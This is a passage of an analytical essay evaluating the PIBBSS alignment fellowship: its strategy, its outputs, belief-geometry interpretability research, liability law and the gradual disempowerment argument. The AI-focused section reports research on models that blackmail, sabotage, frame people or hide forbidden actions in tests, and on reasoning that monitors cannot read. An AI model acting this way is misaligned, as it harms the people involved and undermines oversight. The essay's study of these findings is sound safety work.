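Kidd's main concern was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving from blue-sky research towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Kidd thought this would be a mistake, even though it might bring in money, and urged PIBBSS to "embrace the weird". The lead of that year's fellowship agreed, and shared Kidd's view that PIBBSS should explain publicly how it selects applicants and sets research priorities. A mentor who worked on interpretability disagreed.

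Ammann, who no longer led PIBBSS and was speaking only for herself, confirmed that there had been a change. It began with her own doubts in the summer of 2023 and affected PIBBSS's strategy from the start of 2024. She still believed in basic research on intelligent behaviour across many kinds of system, but after the first two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She thought many theoretical projects had seemed compelling but produced nothing tangible because the researchers had not had to turn abstract notions into something they could measure in experiments.

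Ammann argued that a theory on its own gives researchers little help in deciding what to work on next, or even in telling whether they are making progress. She judges a theory by whether people can use it to intervene in a system, or to design one, and get the result they intended. She therefore wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious research that starts from theory, draws on several disciplines and is tested repeatedly against real systems. A project with no such test yet could stay, but the researchers' main job would be to find one.

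Engineers rate a technology's readiness on a scale from a basic principle to a proven product. Ammann used a similar scale for ideas to explain where PIBBSS could help most. She wanted it to take ideas from levels 1–3, where they are barely formed, to levels 5–7, where they have some early evidence and can compete for support elsewhere. She saw few other places where a very early idea could be tested and revised quickly.

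She also said that about 10 to 15% of each fellowship cohort should be people doing experimental machine-learning projects, partly because the work is useful and partly because their presence improves the group. If the share rose above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential.

The limit answers only part of Kidd's worry, because it restricts the number of people but not what everyone else uses to test their ideas. Language models are cheap and quick to experiment on, and they are closer to future AI than an ecosystem is. If most of the biologists and philosophers also test their theories on language models, PIBBSS could study much the same things as an interpretability team while staying well under 20%.

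Mainstream interpretability has meanwhile moved further from blue-sky research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and seven colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team there once aimed mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These decisions leave more room for an organisation that focuses on the long term. They also suggest that well-resourced specialists encountered the problem Ammann described and chose a more drastic remedy.

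### Studying AI directly

The case for learning from natural systems began with the observation that nobody can examine an AI system that does not exist yet. Developers can now examine systems that blackmail people in tests and cover up forbidden actions in real use, and they can retrain those systems and see what changes. A sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone who can do this should study natural systems such as newts.

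Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, had given an answer in the discussion of Kidd's donation. He wrote that current deep-learning systems are probably closer to advanced AI than any other stand-in, but that researchers who forget they are stand-ins make characteristic mistakes. He wanted theorists to experiment on these systems early, without first working through long stages of philosophy and mathematics. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Charles Darwin, the thermodynamics pioneer Sadi Carnot or the information theorist Claude Shannon had depended on such quick feedback from experiments. Teixeira thought that Carnot and Shannon must have gained from the industrial technology of their day, and that PIBBSS would admit people like them.

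How far experiments on a current model can take a researcher is clearer from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop older Claude models misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often each copy misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

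| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

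In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, so they resembled the tests much less than the other training did. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text modelled on the tests, and they produced the best results in a separate, broader audit. Training on imitations of the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

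Nobody could have run this experiment in 2022. It answers a question Ammann's critics care about, how to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, and it required no theory of evolution or markets.

Seven months later, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This account is bleaker, but the two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over, whereas Lindsey described what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they do not fully understand why their best methods work.

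Other Anthropic research helps explain why good test results are hard to interpret. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training but first had them read different documents about their intended values. The models could come away with different values, which no one could have predicted from the alignment training alone. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes direct study harder because people have less to read when they check what a model is doing.

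So the problem of epistemic access is smaller but remains, and part of it now arises within existing models, whose behaviour in one situation can be a poor guide to their behaviour in another. Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. This supports only half of Ammann's case, because Teixeira's point that current models are imperfect stand-ins does not show that brains or markets are better ones. The most plausible use of brains and markets now is to suggest ideas that researchers can test on AI models.

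Kutasov and colleagues did something close to this. They reasoned that a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology, so they wrote about 12,000 stories in which AI characters set healthy boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding the stories to other training documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although few if any of the stories resembled the tests.

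Here a lesson from a natural system helped with an artificial one, but this gives Ammann's second premise little support. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human patterns even if minds in general shared no principles. The researchers are also unsure whether the psychology mattered, since stories about any AI that was kind and ethical might have worked equally well. They could find out by comparing stories that use the psychology with stories that don't.

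### Geoffrey Irving's case for outside experts

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, has also supported recruiting from other disciplines. He argued in a talk on 28 October 2025 that people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, most of them into a handful of approaches, so a new angle is more likely to transform the problem than it would be in a mature field. He named complexity theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists among those who might see something that alignment researchers have missed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about AI risk shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, when they built their own intellectual world.

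Irving's reasons only partly overlap with Ammann's. He wants outsiders mainly for their tools, and his leading examples of transformative ideas come from theoretical computer science, where a few insights made modern cryptography possible. An economist could bring a useful theorem about incentives to alignment even if markets and neural networks shared no deep principles. Irving's argument therefore supports a programme like PIBBSS, but not its premise that such systems share principles.

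He also has practical advice that bears on Habryka's complaint about shared language. Experts need well-posed problems, so he says alignment researchers should state theirs in each discipline's terms and explain what each version leaves out. He welcomes simplified models, provided someone checks whether their lessons hold in real, messy neural networks. Ammann had reached much the same view of theory after PIBBSS's first two years.

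Analogies would be a less reliable basis for safety measures in one of the two possible worlds Irving describes. In Basinland, alignment is hard but forgiving, and developers can combine partial solutions to steer a system towards good behaviour. Ammann's view that intelligent behaviour is "mostly" independent of what a system is made of would be useful there, since lessons drawn from other systems would only need to hold most of the time. In Adversaria, a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safety measure based on an analogy that mostly holds would fail in the cases where the analogy does not. Irving does not know which world is closer to ours, and considers this one of the most important open questions.

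## What the research programme produced

PIBBSS's first summer fellowship, in 2022, gave 20 researchers three months to work on alignment with 14 mentors. About five fellows were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. Two were economists, and the other two came from chemistry and computational social science. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before they started, and each received a stipend of $3,000 a month.

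The organisers kept this format but recruited more senior people. *Retrospective* (Ammann and Nešić, 2024) reported that the typical 2023 fellow was a late-stage PhD student or postdoc, with about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. Mentors were scarce, so a few of the 2023 fellows worked without one.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
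| Place | Mostly remote, with an optional stay in Prague | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Mentors' verdict | 6 of 10 called it a better use of their time than the alternative, and 2 an equally good one | Favourable comments, no figures | 6 of 8 rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10 |
| Weakness reported | Too little written output | Few projects on social systems | Too little technical support for experiments |

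The organisers of PIBBSS's first fellowship estimated in their review that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. They thought the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand.

Roughly half of the programme's projects dealt with general theories of agents, complex systems or minds, and about half of those gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply biology, cognitive science or physics to the foundations of present-day machine learning had more mixed results, and mentors were less excited by them. Those that went well tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.

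The organisers' explanation was that a decision theorist and an alignment researcher already share many concepts, while an evolutionary biologist and a machine-learning engineer have to invent a common vocabulary. Nobody understood well enough which parts of evolution corresponded to which parts of deep learning. Simon's test predicts this difficulty, which arose in the kind of transfer that Ammann's argument most depends on. The organisers' account is more believable because they had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

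Other evidence in the reviews is weaker. The organisers wrote all three reviews and estimated the figures for progress and changed careers themselves. They had no comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, so nobody can tell how many fellows would have moved into AI safety anyway.

The 2022 review also left out the research itself. When a reader asked why, the organisers replied that much of it was unpublished, some was meant only to inform a mentor's work, and some teams were considering whether publication could be hazardous. One project from that summer, on whether reinforcement learning can model how people learn as they develop, did not appear at a cognitive science conference until 2024.

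In 2023 the organisers asked each fellow for three progress reports and ended the programme with a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. They then published a list of all the projects, including one with no written work. The fellow on that project had planned to distinguish honest from manipulative conversation by AI and to ask when a user could justifiably trust a system.

By 2024 the projects had moved closer to current AI, as Kidd had feared. One mentor praised "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer models. In its review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS acknowledged that it needed a better balance of research directions, and called such balance the programme's usual strength.

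### Funding and present work

The renamed organisation, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), keeps the name PIBBSS for its fellowship. After a summer 2026 cohort in London, it planned its first winter cohort, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The fellowship had more than 73 alumni, some of whom had gone on to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and universities (PIBBSS, 2026). PrincInt has also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on mathematical foundations for AI with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto.

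Kidd's $25,000 was a small part of what PIBBSS needed. In 2024 it asked for $3 million to cover 18 months, or $1.2 million for a bare-bones year. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes the foundation's support for a separate track on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

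These grants show that specialist funders thought the fellowship was worth paying for, but they were judging more than its research. Open Philanthropy's money came from its programme for building up the field, so it could be well spent even if few analogies between natural and artificial systems held.

### Computational mechanics

The best-known research result came from outside the fellowship. In January 2024 PIBBSS began supporting a few affiliates for longer periods, including Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) released *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that May. The paper applied a theory from the physics of chaotic systems to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

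The theory is computational mechanics, which describes what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. Suppose a machine with hidden states produces a string of symbols. An observer who knows exactly how the machine works still has to infer its current state from the symbols. "Belief state" here means only the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the machine's possible states.

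Take a machine with two hidden states, A and B. It produces a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise produces a 0. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees a 1 should calculate:

- Belief that the machine was in A: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727
- Belief that it will be in A at the next step: 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

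The second step lowers the figure because the machine may have switched. The observer repeats both steps after every symbol:

| Symbols seen | Belief in A for the latest symbol | Belief in A for the next step | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 1, 1 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 1, 0 | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.502 |

Shai and colleagues write both steps as one formula, η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Here η is the row of current beliefs, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine produces symbol *x* and moves from one given state to another. Multiplying ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries, so dividing by that total makes the new beliefs sum to one.

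With three hidden states, every possible belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a three-state process called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. According to the theory, a network that has learned to predict Mess3 should therefore contain this pattern.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then examined its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers at each position in the sequence that each layer reads and adds to. They used a linear probe to estimate the belief state from weighted sums of those numbers, and the estimates reproduced the fractal.

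A probe that reads 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, where it still worked. When they shuffled the belief states to pair each with the wrong input, the probe put every point near the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it was not simply a product of the network's design.

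In Mess3, belief states and next-symbol probabilities carry the same information, so the probe might have found only the probabilities the network was trained to produce. A second process separates the two. It repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold different beliefs about this process while giving the same odds for the next symbol.

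In a network trained on the second process, distances between the representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that was not useful for predicting the next symbol but would be useful for predicting later ones. The probe could recover this information only by reading all the layers together.

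The experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They did not establish that the networks used the belief states to make predictions.

Later research addressed both limits. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a small transformer approximates the calculation. An exact observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes earlier symbols in parallel. Its attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each symbol and gives distant symbols less weight. A further stage then turns the sum of these corrections into something close to the correct belief state.

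Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five hidden processes running at once. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained networks used about 10, which suggests that representing a more complicated world need not take an unmanageable number of dimensions. Early in training, the networks tended to track the processes separately even when the processes were linked and this made their predictions worse.

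The strongest follow-up, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used ordinary language models. The researchers gave six open models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, without training them on the task. Probes recovered the belief states with R² values that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced a model's belief state with a different one, its predictions shifted to match. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

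This is good evidence that the models use something in these representations. But the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and it remains unclear whether the information beyond the next symbol affects later predictions.

Evidence from everyday text is more limited, because nobody knows its true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged as the theory suggests. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than any single feature in the group, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also performed well when Levinson used it to steer the model's writing. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person.

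*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model is trained on realistic text with a known hidden variable planted in it. The model tracked the variable, though less precisely than an ideal observer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that interact.

### What the result means for Ammann's case

Computational mechanics is a good answer to Habryka's complaint that complex systems research contains no substantive claims. Researchers used it to make a precise prediction about the inside of a neural network, the prediction could have failed, and others have built on the work. It also fits Ammann's later view that theory should be tested against real systems.

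This work gives less support to the claim that intelligent behaviour follows shared principles in nature and in machines. The researchers applied a mathematical method to AI and tested it there, but did not observe a brain, an ecosystem or a market. The mathematics implies that any optimal predictor must distinguish the same belief states, whatever it is made of, which is the sort of principle Ammann has in mind. Showing that animals share it would require a similar experiment on animals.

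Even then, the principle would concern prediction, and two systems with identical beliefs about the world could pursue opposite aims. Reading a model's beliefs might help people notice when its statements contradict those beliefs, but nobody has yet shown this with belief geometry.

PIBBSS's share of the credit is also uncertain. In the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann called its support for Shai a great example of helping an early idea to develop, but added that Shai's ideas were "already relatively mature" compared with others it might support. PIBBSS seems to have helped Shai find an audience for a promising line of research and test it on AI, which is valuable but easier than creating a new line of research.

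### Liability law and other projects

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, joined the 2023 fellowship and wrote *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil proposes strict liability for the harm that advanced AI causes, so developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts could not make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted it or destroyed the courts, so Weil would also have them award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in cases of less severe harm.

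Suppose one kind of AI failure causes 1,000 minor accidents for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost £500 billion. Adding £500 million in punitive damages to each minor accident would make developers bear the expected cost of the catastrophe in advance, giving them a financial reason to prevent it. But courts would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, which is the problem of epistemic access again.

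Weil's work is a clear success for recruiting outsiders, since few computer scientists could have written it. But it applies law to the companies that make AI and does not treat law as a model of how AI behaves. Kidd named the work of Weil, Shai and Martín Soto as highlights of PIBBSS's record. Soto looked for an ideal decision-making algorithm and found one with many but not all of the desired properties. None of the three learned about AI by observing a natural or social system. Soto's project is closer to what Ammann calls idealisation.

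Some fellows followed the original idea more closely. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulation in which artificial agents work out a community's rules by watching who obeys or breaks them, and published the work with Tan Zhi-Xuan in 2024. Aron Vallinder used ideas from cultural evolution to study cooperation between language models.

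These projects show that biology and social science can suggest experiments on AI. None has yet led to follow-up work comparable to that on computational mechanics. One 2023 fellow said that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. That was worth finding out, but it is a reason to expect methods to transfer slowly.

### Gradual disempowerment

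Ammann drew more directly on social systems in *Gradual Disempowerment*, written with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and three others in January 2025. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, which gives their leaders a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

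If AI could do most of this more cheaply, that reason would weaken. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' consent, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their taxpayers. The changes could also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People could lose control without any AI system rebelling. The mining firm in Ammann's earlier example served cyclists only while it needed their money, and this argument extends the point to whole societies.

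Economists and political scientists know about the institutions at risk, so their knowledge applies to the problem directly, without any analogy to machines. The paper therefore avoids the main weakness of Ammann's 2022 argument, but for the same reason it cannot confirm that argument.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that people who are no longer needed would become powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they do well in many democracies because they have votes, savings and legal rights. People might keep all three and use AI that reliably served them to defend their interests. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, whereas nobody running an AI-based economy would expect to become an unneeded worker. Competition could also penalise countries and companies that spent resources on people they no longer needed. How well votes and property would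 protect people therefore depends on whether they could enforce those rights once their labour had lost its value.
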